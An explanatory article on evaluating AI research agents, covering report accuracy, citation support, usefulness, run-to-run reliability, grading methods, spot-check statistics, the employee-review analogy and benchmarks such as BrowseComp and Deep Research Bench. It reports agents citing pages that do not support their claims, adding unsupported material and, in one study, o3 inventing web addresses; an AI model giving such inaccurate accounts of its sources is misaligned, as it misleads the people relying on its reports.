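# How developers check whether AI research agents are accurate, well sourced and useful

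## What does a research agent produce, and what can be wrong with it?

A research agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that searches, reads and reasons over many steps and returns an answer or a report with sources. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and several Chinese companies offer such agents, often under the name "deep research". People use them for market analysis, literature reviews, checks on a company before an acquisition and ordinary consumer questions. The person who orders a report has usually not read the pages it is based on, so they can easily miss mistakes in a fluent report with many links.

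*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, distinguishes them from an older technique called retrieval-augmented generation. That technique follows a fixed sequence in which the software fetches the passages most similar to the question and the model writes a short answer from them. A research agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far, and it produces a structured report that has to reconcile many sources.

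### How the agent works

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a research agent's work to three actions. The agent can search, which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. It can fetch, which returns the content of one page, or it can stop and write. The agent adds the result of each action to the task history, which the model uses to choose the next action.

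In an invented example, a city wants its residents to replace gas boilers with heat pumps, electric machines that warm a house by drawing heat from the outside air or the ground. Its housing office asks an agent to compare the heat-pump subsidies in three other cities and recommend one. Northport pays every household a flat grant of €5,000. Eastvale offers an interest-free loan. Millbrook covers a share of the bill, with a larger share for poorer households.

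The agent begins by planning how to split the request into parts: what each city pays, who qualifies, what the scheme has cost and how many households have used it. With Google's current agents, the user can correct this plan before the search starts (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*). *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent that saves its plan to a separate memory, because a long task can exceed the 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can hold at once. When that happens, the software cuts off some of the text, and an unsaved plan would be lost with it.

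The agent then sends a query about Northport's grant, looks over the snippets and opens the city's own page. In Anthropic's design, a lead agent divides the work among subagents, which are other language models that search at the same time, so each of the three cities could have its own subagent. The subagents return condensed findings to the lead agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes the working documents of one such system: a plan, research notes of about a page each and a numbered list of the web addresses that the subagents have verified. The model that writes the report draws on these documents, so it may describe Millbrook's scheme from a note about the city's page rather than from the page itself, and an error in the note then passes into the report.

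The notes usually have gaps. If they don't show how many Eastvale households failed to repay their loans, for example, the agent searches again. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, say that Google's agent also formulates queries, reads results, identifies gaps and searches again. When the lead agent decides it has enough material, it writes the report. Anthropic's system then passes the text and the documents to a separate citation agent, which finds the places where citations belong. In a design like this, the citation agent decides which page supports a sentence after the sentence has been written, so the sentence may have come from somewhere other than the linked page.

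Products differ in speed and style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) they increasingly follow the same sequence: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. According to the documentation for Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical task takes about 80 searches and 250,000 tokens of input, and costs one to three dollars. The more thorough version may use 160 searches and 900,000 tokens. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes, and the software ends any task still running at 60 minutes.

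A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's searches, the pages it opened, its reasoning and its final text. The housing office normally sees only the last few pages of the transcript.

### Four questions about one report

When the report on the three subsidies arrives, a developer has to answer four separate questions to judge how good it is.

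- **Accuracy:** are its claims true? A claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own, such as "Northport pays €5,000 per household".
- **Sourcing:** do the cited pages support the claims beside them?
- **Usefulness:** does the report give the city what it needs to choose a scheme?
- **Reliability:** would another run on the same request be as good?

A claim can be true even though its citation is wrong. Northport does pay €5,000, but the link might lead to the city's page on solar panels, and an official who follows it cannot confirm the figure. Bad citations are common. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests agents on unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations to real papers and trial records. One AI grader marked 15.9% of them as not supporting the claim, and another marked 10.6%. The audit detected no association between these citations and whether the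 answer was otherwise well grounded, though it did not prove the two independent. A bad link is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the answer is bad, and an otherwise sound answer may still contain bad links.

In the reverse case, the report represents its source accurately, but the source is wrong. Eastvale might have lowered its loan limit from €10,000 to €6,000 in the spring and left the old page online. A report that gives €10,000 and cites the old page matches its source but would mislead the city.

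A report can also leave out something the city needs to know, even if every figure is correct and every link supports its sentence. Suppose the agent recommends Northport's flat grant because it is the simplest to run. Most houses in the city that asked for the report are old and need €4,000 of new wiring before a heat pump can go in, and Northport's grant does not cover wiring. The city didn't ask about wiring and the report doesn't mention it, but that cost decides whether residents can afford to take part. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such points implicit requirements. For example, a well-informed reader expects an explanation of a medical treatment to cover side effects or costs, whether or not the question mentions them. The paper scored leading agents against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that experts wrote for each task. On average, the agents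 met fewer than 68% of the criteria, and missed implicit context was one of the two main reasons.

In real reports too, better analysis doesn't always come with better sourcing. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank JPMorgan Chase, compared stock-market research by four commercial agents. Google's Gemini had the best overall score for qualities such as coherence and depth, 2.31 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.02 for OpenAI's agent. But the cited sources supported only 69.6% of Gemini's claims, compared with 86.0% of OpenAI's. The study tested 2025 versions of both products, so these figures don't show which is better now.

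Yu and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between two research systems that anyone can inspect. They had a language model look for faults in 100 runs of each. The first system drifted from the user's request in 51 runs and added material the evidence didn't support in 25. The second drifted in 7 and added unsupported material in 80. A developer who ranked the systems by only one of these faults would have the order wrong for the other.

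Reliability is a property of the agent, and a single report can't show it. The agent might find an audit of Millbrook's scheme that discusses wiring, and advise the city accordingly. Given the same request the next day, it might open a different page first and never find the audit. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six agent set-ups on a collection of programming tasks. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text they produced, and these early differences grew into fundamentally different strategies. Anthropic describes similar behavior in research, where one agent may search three sources and another ten from the same starting point. Some of this variation is harmless, since different routes can lead to equally good reports, but only repeated runs can show how much.

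### Why a report is harder to grade than a quiz or a program

Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The easiest to score resemble a quiz. Sharma and colleagues give the example of asking which material has a certain pair of physical properties. The only acceptable answer is gallium nitride, so a grader just has to check whether the agent's answer matches. Computer programs are almost as easy to score. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, gives the agent a reported problem in real software and then runs the software's own tests. The agent passes if its change makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

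The heat-pump report has no answer key, because no single report is the right one. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One report might estimate total demand under three scenarios and test how far the result depends on assumptions about income. Another might divide older people into groups, such as active retirees and those who live alone, and look for business opportunities in each. Both fulfil the request, and a company could reasonably want either.

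Even a score that combines several qualities depends on how they are weighted. Wu and colleagues compared nine systems on 40 tasks, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research came first with 83.08 points out of 100, just ahead of LongCat-DeepResearch, from the Chinese company Meituan, with 82.62. ChatGPT scored higher on evidence and readability, while LongCat scored higher on insight, which covers reasoning and synthesis. Insight and readability each counted for 20% of the total. If insight had counted for 25% and readability for 15%, LongCat would have come first.

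Experts also differ on what a complete report contains. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a market scan, an acquisition review and a scientific report need different standards of completeness. Even within one city hall, an energy engineer may think a comparison of subsidies is incomplete without data on how the pumps perform in a cold winter, while the treasurer may want it to include the cost of processing applications. Neither is wrong, and a grader who applies one expert's standard will mark down a report that meets only the other's.

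A report can also become inaccurate as the web changes. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, grades each claim against the cited page as it stands at the time of grading. It graded one set of finished answers three times, and the average score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices, review counts and similar details had changed. Answer keys also go out of date, and a grader with an old key may mark an agent wrong for finding the new loan limit in Eastvale. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that agents often fail to search for changes that affect a request when the request does not mention them.

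Length adds a difficulty of its own. Haque and colleagues counted an average of 19 to 27 checkable claims per report, depending on the agent. Suppose a report contains 25 claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, and that errors occur independently. The chance that the whole report is free of error is

0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47,

or slightly less than half. Independence is a simplification: one misread page can spoil several claims at once, which leaves more reports clean and makes the others worse. But a level of accuracy that would earn a high mark on a quiz can still put an error in every second report. The errors also differ in weight. A wrong founding date for Eastvale's loan program would do no harm, whereas a wrong figure for the grant could change the recommendation. A bare count of errors treats the two alike.

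### Code, language models and people as graders

A grader is whatever assigns the score, and developers can use three kinds. Code applies a fixed rule, such as that every link in the heat-pump report must open. It is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can reject a correct answer in a form its programmer did not foresee. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, can process free text and assess whether Millbrook's page supports the sentence that cites it, but its verdicts may vary between attempts, and developers need to compare them with human ones. A human expert can recognize that the wiring cost matters more than anything else in the report, but expert review is slow and expensive. In preliminary work by Haque and colleagues, each reviewer spent tens of hours grading a single financial report.

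## How far is checking an agent like reviewing a new employee's work?

No organization can have experts review everything an agent writes, and managers have the same difficulty with new employees. A manager who redid all of a new analyst's work would gain nothing from hiring the analyst, so most managers evaluate people in stages. They test candidates before hiring, read the first pieces of work closely, move on to spot checks, and give more freedom to those whose work has proved reliable.

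Many companies now compare checking AI to reviewing a new employee's work. In *LLM evaluation*, an IBM explainer, McGrath and Jonker describe a new hire who has an excellent resume and finishes every task quickly. They argue that companies need to review a language model's work for the same reason they review the new hire's. IBM sells software for managing AI models, and the article uses the comparison as an illustration, without evidence that it leads to better checking. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* gives similar advice to human-resources departments. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, cite a 2025 study in which 76% of executives said they viewed AI agents more as coworkers than as tools.

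### From the job interview to working alone

The idea of interviewing a model comes from *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published in the newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2025. Mollick argues that choosing a model by a general-knowledge benchmark is as poor a method as choosing a vice president by SAT scores, which no company would do. He says a company should instead give several models realistic tasks from the job, run each task more than once and have experts assess the results. OpenAI did this on a large scale with GDPval, a test built from professionals' real work.

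When the work involves judgment, the interview can show a model's biases. Mollick gave several models a short pitch for a company that delivers guacamole by drone, and asked each model ten times to rate the idea from 1 to 10. He would have given it a 2 or less. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely from one another. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 rated it lower. A model's ratings can be consistent and still wrong, and a model that always rates ideas three or four points too high will push every user in the same direction.

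A period of close review follows the interview. Workday's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* recommends "shadow mode", in which the agent drafts replies to customers, a person writes the replies that are sent, and the team compares the two. A housing office could do the same by having an official and an agent separately compare the same three heat-pump subsidies.

Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here’s How to Give One* describes Asymbl, a firm with about 170 human employees and 200 agents. Every week its salespeople go through one agent's emails line by line. Another agent oversees production of a 10- to 15-page weekly briefing for the chief executive. It once delivered the briefing without new data analysis, so Asymbl added checks on the data, the analysis and the layout before the briefing reaches the chief executive. The article shows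 how such reviews work but not how much they help, because the sales agent runs on Salesforce's own software and the article doesn't compare Asymbl with a firm that reviews less.

isolved's *An AI Agent's First Review* proposes that a named person spot-check the agent each month by grading a fixed number of its interactions. The sample has to be random, because complaints only reveal failures that somebody has already noticed.

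Some evidence suggests that people give agents more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for moments when they needed to step in, instead of approving every step. But people who go on to use an agent hundreds of times may have been more trusting from the start. The figures also don't show whether the agent's record justified the extra freedom.

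### What a clean spot check proves

Suppose an official picks 30 claims at random from an agent's reports, checks them all and finds no error. If the agent gets a share *p* of its claims wrong, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The official can then ask how high *p* would have to be for a clean sample to be a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The true error rate could therefore still be almost 10%. This figure is a 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3/*n* for *n* claims checked without finding an error (the "rule of three"). *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) works through the same case for factory inspection, where 30 samples without a failure show only that the product is at least 90% reliable. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication.

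| Claims checked, no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate | Average errors in a 25-claim report at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 60 | 5% | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.75 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.25 |

The bound is a worst case, and the agent may be much better. But a small sample is also easy to pass. If an agent gets one claim in twenty wrong, a reviewer who checks 30 claims will find no errors about 21% of the time.

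The rule assumes independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. Errors in the same report may not be independent, because one misread page can cause several of them, so the official should draw the 30 claims from many reports. The official also has to choose the claims at random, because checking only those that are easy to look up wouldn't show how accurate the hard ones are.

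The probability of an error stays constant only if the worker and the kind of work stay the same. Finding no errors in thirty claims about subsidies in large cities with good websites doesn't show that the work will be as accurate for small towns that publish their rules in scanned documents.

The checker also has to notice errors. If the official misses half of them, 30 claims that seem clean are compatible with a true error rate of about 19%.

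Earlier evidence can change the conclusion too. Winkler, Smith and Fryback object in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the rule of three ignores what the checker already knew. Suppose earlier tests had put the agent's error rate at 15%. At that rate, all 30 claims would be clean less than 1% of the time, so the official should ask whether the agent has improved, the new tasks were easier or the checking was careless. If earlier tests of the same agent on similar work had instead produced 270 clean claims, the total would be 300 and the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 1%.

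### Where the comparison breaks down

Managers review a new employee's work with expectations learned from working with people, and some of these mislead them about a language model. A person who writes clearly and keeps tidy references has often taken care over the figures too, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it has misread the source.

Polished text can make people worse at checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people judged AI-generated answers when given different kinds of supporting information. Those given an explanation written by a language model trusted the AI more, accepted more of its answers and were worse at detecting its errors than those given only the source document.

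Managers also assume that someone who can do a hard task can do an easier one of the same kind. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would answer a basic arithmetic question, but it got the arithmetic wrong. According to research summarized in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people are good at predicting how a person will do on one task from that person's performance on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model.

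Models have improved greatly since those studies, but their abilities were still uneven in late 2025. By Mollick's account, the best ones did better than human experts in personal financial advice but much worse than pharmacists. An official who finds the agent's sums correct therefore can't assume that it also reads eligibility rules correctly. Each kind of claim needs its own sample, so the official would need 90 error-free claims to have 30 each for amounts, eligibility rules and dates.

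An employee's record also belongs to one person, who changes little from day to day. The company behind an agent can replace the model overnight without changing the agent's name or web page. Sixty error-free claims by the old model are little evidence of how accurate the new one is, and strictly the count should restart at zero. For this reason, Mollick advises companies to repeat the interview several times a year.

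New employees also learn from correction, and developers can store corrections for an agent outside the model. When one of Asymbl's agents misses a goal, a manager looks for the cause and changes the agent's written instructions. tianpan.co's *Onboarding an Agent Like a Junior Engineer Is a Category Error* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that an agent never comes to know a company's systems, however often it works with them, because it keeps nothing from one task to the next. But somebody has to write each correction down, and the agent may apply it too narrowly or too broadly. An analyst who has once used an outdated loan limit will probably become more careful about old pages in general, while an agent told to check the date of Eastvale's loan page may go on trusting an old page from Millbrook.

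One new analyst produces about as much as one manager can read, but an agent can produce far more, as software companies have already found. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes. Automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

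The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the lighter review may have done no harm, though some faults take longer to appear. Software also has a second safeguard in automatic tests, which research reports usually lack.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research software and found that another person had formally reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from people who run fleets of agents, compared with about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for these people was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents account for at most part of the gap.

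Finally, an employee who hands in careless figures risks a bad evaluation or even losing their job. An agent has no career to lose, so a manager who thinks of it as an employee may rely on a sense of responsibility it doesn't have. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* with 813 managers in finance and human resources. All had 20 minutes to review five documents with deliberate errors. Some read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool, others that ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, had written them, and the rest that Alex, a human employee, had written them.

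Across the whole group, the label made no significant difference. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, the "AI employee" label lowered review accuracy by 16% compared with the "AI tool" label. The accuracy measure combines the share of errors that a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. These managers also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI, and asked more often for someone else to review the work. The "human employee" label had no comparable effect on accuracy.

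In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that people carefully read a draft from an AI tool because their own name will be on it. With an AI employee, they tend to assume that the organization wouldn't have given them a bad one.

The effect appeared only in a subgroup, which makes it weaker evidence than a difference across all 813 managers would be. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by members of the same team, reports an 18% drop in the number of errors found. Ferrazzi and Smith repeat that figure without mentioning the subgroup. Still, the experiment suggests a sensible precaution, which is to use the methods of a staff review without giving the agent a name and a job title.

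### What a developer can do with an agent but not with a new hire

In other respects an agent is easier to assess than a person. It can complete 300 trial assignments before it does any real work, which no job candidate would agree to do. If it gets all 300 right, the developer can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that its failure rate on such assignments is below about 1%. The developer can also repeat the same assignments with every new version of the model, which removes much of the problem of an agent's behavior changing overnight.

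*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents as colleagues by placing them in a simulated organization and checking many separate aspects of their conduct. For example, 72 checks across 46 tasks cover whether the agent verifies its figures against authoritative records.

Such tests take a lot of preparation, because somebody has to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good result. They also predict performance only on similar work. If the housing office tested an agent with three hundred questions about national statistics, it would learn little about how well the agent handles local subsidy rules.

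The agent's lack of memory is an advantage in testing. If it reports the wrong loan limit for Eastvale, the developer can change its instructions and run exactly the same request again to see whether the change helped. A human analyst would remember the first attempt. Every copy of an agent also uses the same model and instructions, so a test of one copy applies to all of them, which isn't true of new hires. But the copies share the same faults too, so ten of them may all misread the same table, while ten analysts would probably make different mistakes.

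A developer can read a transcript of how the agent worked, whereas a manager rarely knows which pages an analyst opened or ignored, or how long the analyst spent on each. The developer might find that the agent never opened Northport's page and took the €5,000 figure from a search snippet. The figure is correct, but the same method will produce a wrong one when a snippet is out of date. Kathy Baxter, an AI architect at Salesforce, says an agent that reaches the right outcome by the wrong process is a liability. However, transcripts are long, and reading them takes up the limited time developers also need for reading the reports.

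### When to relax the review

People disagree about how far to step back from reviewing agents' work, most openly in programming. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the two extremes. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review the code. Debian, which maintains a free operating system, and the security organization OWASP require human review of every change because they worry about security and want a person to be responsible.

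Those who favor less review argue that constant checking becomes a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, and in a company experiment people noticed fewer dangerous commands as their sessions grew longer. Anthropic published these figures to support its own automatic alternative. Ferrazzi and Smith add that a manager who treats every agent as an intern may waste time on work the agent already does reliably.

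The case for keeping people involved is that automated checks haven't relieved them of the work of reviewing. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company, and those who used AI to help with reviews reported no less difficulty keeping up. In interviews, developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Many have responded by changing what they look at. Of the 322 who answered a question about this, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters such as the purpose and design of a change. For a research report, the equivalent would be for a person to judge whether the comparison of subsidies answers the city's question and leave the link checking to software.

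*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) explains that the goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. People often don't do this. The paper cites evidence that they rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check, although that effort doesn't show whether the output is right. A long report with 80 sources may therefore receive less scrutiny than a short one.

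People also judge AI and human colleagues differently. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found that students trusted human experts more but relied on AI more, partly because asking an AI was socially easier. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave an algorithm's numerical predictions more weight than a person's. It also cites experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative.

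Trust is thus a poor guide to how much checking an agent needs, and it varies from person to person. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), users of an AI system for literature reviews rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 3.02 out of 5 on average, with ratings spread across the whole scale. *Verification Without Distrust* suggests that checking can be routine, regardless of how much anyone trusts the system.

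A routine still needs a rule for what to check, which can be based on time. Mollick's *Management as AI superpower* compares the time a person would need to do a task alone with the time needed to request and evaluate the AI's version, and factors in the chance that this version is good enough. Suppose an official would need 10 hours to do the subsidy comparison alone, but 3 to write the request and check the agent's report. If the official does the work alone whenever the report fails, the agent saves time on average only if more than 30% of its reports are good enough. Lighter checking lowers that threshold but lets more errors through.

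The official can therefore decide claim by claim whether to check. The value of a check is the chance that the claim is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the harm the error would do if left in. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors and takes 10 minutes, and a wrong figure for Northport's grant would cause 40 hours of rework for the city. Checking that figure saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 hours on average. A wrong founding date for Eastvale's loan program would take 10 minutes to correct, so checking it saves less than half a minute on average. If the agent's error rate later falls to 1%, checking the grant figure still saves about 19 minutes, nearly twice the time the check takes.

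## How is an agent graded when the right answer is known?

The simplest way to test an agent is to ask it a question whose answer the developer already knows. Developers call that answer the ground truth, and a benchmark's ground truths make up its answer key. With a key, software can grade thousands of runs without an expert. The hard part is writing the questions, because a current agent can answer most ordinary factual questions with one search.

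### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to solve this problem. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes BrowseComp's questions as deliberately difficult for both people and language models, with short answers that a grader can easily verify. One question asks for the title of a publication and tells the agent only what the text is about, that it appeared before a certain month, and a little about two of its three authors.

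A writer can produce such a question by working backwards from the answer. Suppose the answer is Harrowby, an invented town. The writer finds out that its council began subsidizing heat pumps in 2014, that the mayor at the time had once coached swimmers, and that the town library burned down two years later. Many towns fit each fact, but perhaps only Harrowby fits all three. An agent that starts from the clues may have to look into hundreds of towns, while a person who knows the answer can confirm it from three pages. But the writer can't be certain that no other town fits, and an agent that finds a second one will get no credit.

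Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 1,266 questions with their answers and asked for web pages that support each answer. The model proposed evidence for 1,142 of them, although it invented some of the web addresses. When o3 had to find the answers to 830 of the same questions itself, it got between 49% and 63% right, depending on the search engine.

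### Comparing an answer with the key

The strictest rule is exact match, where the agent's answer must match the answer key character for character. Anthropic recommends it for questions with objectively correct answers, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. It works well if the developer tells the agent what format to use. Otherwise, "5,000 euros" fails against a key of "€5,000".

Some numbers need a tolerance. If the correct answer is that 12,400 households have used Northport's grant, a developer might accept any answer within 2%, from 12,152 to 12,648, because pages round the figure differently. But the city has set the grant at exactly €5,000, so an answer of €4,950 is wrong.

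For a list, the grader has to consider both what the agent found and what it added. Suppose the question is which towns around Eastvale offer loans for heat pumps, and the key contains six. One agent names five towns, and four of them are in the key. Its precision, the share of its items that are correct, is 4/5, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the key's items that it found, is 4/6, or about 67%. The F1 score combines the two:

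F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

Another agent names 20 towns, including all six in the key. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 30%, and its F1 score is about 0.46. A developer who measured only recall would rank this agent first, even though 14 of its 20 towns are wrong.

Precision is a fair measure only if the answer key is complete. If the key omits a seventh town that offers loans, an agent that finds it loses precision for a correct answer. For lists that nobody can complete with confidence, *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures only recall and usually limits how many items an agent may return. For example, a task about a company's current projects might allow 15 items and require them to include the three most prominent projects.

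A language model can also check whether two answers mean the same thing. Bosse and colleagues use one to recognize that "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" are the same place, which comparing characters would miss. In BrowseComp-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each final answer with the key. This is a much narrower job than grading a report, because the judge is given the right answer. But different judges may grade close cases differently, such as "Northport County" for "Northport", so a developer comparing two agents should use the same judge for both.

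### Deep Research Bench and its frozen web

Bosse and colleagues at the research company FutureSearch wanted to test agents on realistic tasks, similar to those an analyst does. The first version of their benchmark had 89 task instances in eight categories, with answers that skilled people had worked out. About 40% of the instances came from FutureSearch's work for clients. Another 25% were based on research already on the web, such as analyses by the consulting firm Deloitte, and the researchers blocked the agents from opening the pages with the answers. The researchers invented the remaining 35%.

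| Category | Instances | What the agent has to return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find number | 18 | A reliable figure, its source and an excerpt | 0 or 1 |
| Find dataset | 12 | Links to relevant datasets | Recall |
| Validate claim | 12 | The probability that a claim is true | Closeness to the analysts' probability |
| Find original source | 11 | The page where a claim originated | 0 or 1 |
| Derive number | 10 | A figure that no page states but others imply | 0 or 1, sometimes with a tolerance |
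| Populate reference class | 10 | All cases that fit a description | F1 or recall |
| Gather evidence | 9 | The key evidence on a question | Recall |
| Compile dataset | 7 | A table with given columns | F1 or recall |

To earn the point in the first category, the agent must give the right number and support it with an excerpt from a web page at least as reliable as the answer key's source. For some instances no reliable source exists, and the agent should say that it can't find the number. Deriving a number is harder because the agent has to find several figures and combine them, and one wrong figure makes the result wrong.

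The claims category has no certain answers at all. One of its claims is that a median ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a median Google search. The agent gives a probability *a* that the claim is true, and human analysts have given a probability *h*. The score is

1 − |*a* − *h*| / max(*h*, 1 − *h*).

If the analysts say 20% and the agent says 50%, the score is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with better judgment than the analysts would lose points. The formula is also lenient, because an agent that answers 50% to every claim never scores below 0.5. The researchers warn against comparing scores between categories because the tasks are too different, and the formula's leniency is another reason not to.

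All these scores would be unstable on the live web, because somebody may publish a page that answers a task or take down the page it depends on. FutureSearch avoids this with RetroSearch, a store of web pages that it saved when it created the tasks. The median task has from about 10,000 pages for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence.

When an agent sends a query, RetroSearch runs an ordinary Google search. It then looks for each result in its own store and in other web archives, and drops any page that has no saved copy. A small language model writes new snippets for the remaining pages, and the agent receives them in the same format as normal Google results. If the agent opens a page, it gets the saved version.

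Bosse and colleagues ran agents based on 11 models on both this frozen web and the live one to see how closely the results matched. Nine of the 11 scored lower on the frozen pages, by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The order of the models stayed broadly similar. OpenAI's o3, for example, was at or near the top both times, with 0.51 live and 0.46 frozen, and GPT-4 Turbo was near the bottom, with 0.27 and 0.23. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning fell from third on the live web to fifth on the frozen one. The frozen web can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but it is less reliable for comparing agents of similar ability, especially with only two runs per task.

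The store may lack a page that an agent needs, particularly if a new agent searches in a way the store's builders didn't foresee. It may also lack some of the misleading pages on the real web, which would make the tasks too easy. Bosse and colleagues consider this second problem especially important, because it is easier to predict the path to the right answer than the many paths to wrong ones.

### Telling bad searching from bad reasoning

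If an agent answers a BrowseComp question wrongly, the search engine may never have returned the right page, or the agent may have read the page and drawn the wrong conclusion. BrowseComp's score doesn't distinguish between these failures. BrowseComp-Plus separates them by having agents answer 830 of the original questions using a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead of the web.

To build it, Chen and colleagues gave 14 university students the pages that o3 had proposed as evidence. The students marked the passages that support each clue and searched for more evidence where some was missing. This took over 400 hours in all. To collect pages that look relevant but don't help, the researchers had a language model split each question into about seven simpler ones, then searched for these and saved the results. On average, a question has about six pages of evidence and 76 distracting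 ones.

When the document collection is fixed, a developer can change the search engine without changing the agent. Chen and colleagues compared an older search method, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with a newer one that uses a language model to compare meanings. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with the older method and 70.1% with the newer one. Claude Opus 4 went from 15.5% to 36.1%. A developer who tested Opus 4 with the older method and GPT-5 with the newer one would have greatly overstated the difference between the models.

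In another test, the researchers gave each model all the evidence for each question, so it didn't need to search. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% with the better search method to 93.5%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 10.4% to 83.3%. The gap between the two models shrank from 25 percentage points to 10. Qwen's main weakness was searching, and it had made fewer than one search per question on average. Its developers would gain more by training it to search persistently than by improving its reasoning about documents it already has.

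The set-up can also limit an agent's accuracy. To save money, the researchers normally showed the agents only the first 512 tokens (about a page) of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, so Chen and colleagues repeated some tests with about 9.8 million. The newer search method lost some of its lead but still gave more accurate answers than the older one. The collection may also be skewed toward pages that o3 finds easily, because o3 proposed the first batch of evidence, though the students replaced many of those pages.

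### Which tests have agents nearly solved?

By late 2026, BrowseComp was one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model of that name answered 91.5% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 5 answered 90.8%. R&D World (2026) lists 93.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when several agents work together and 88.0% for one agent. A year earlier, GPT-5 with Google search had scored 59.9% on the BrowseComp-Plus questions.

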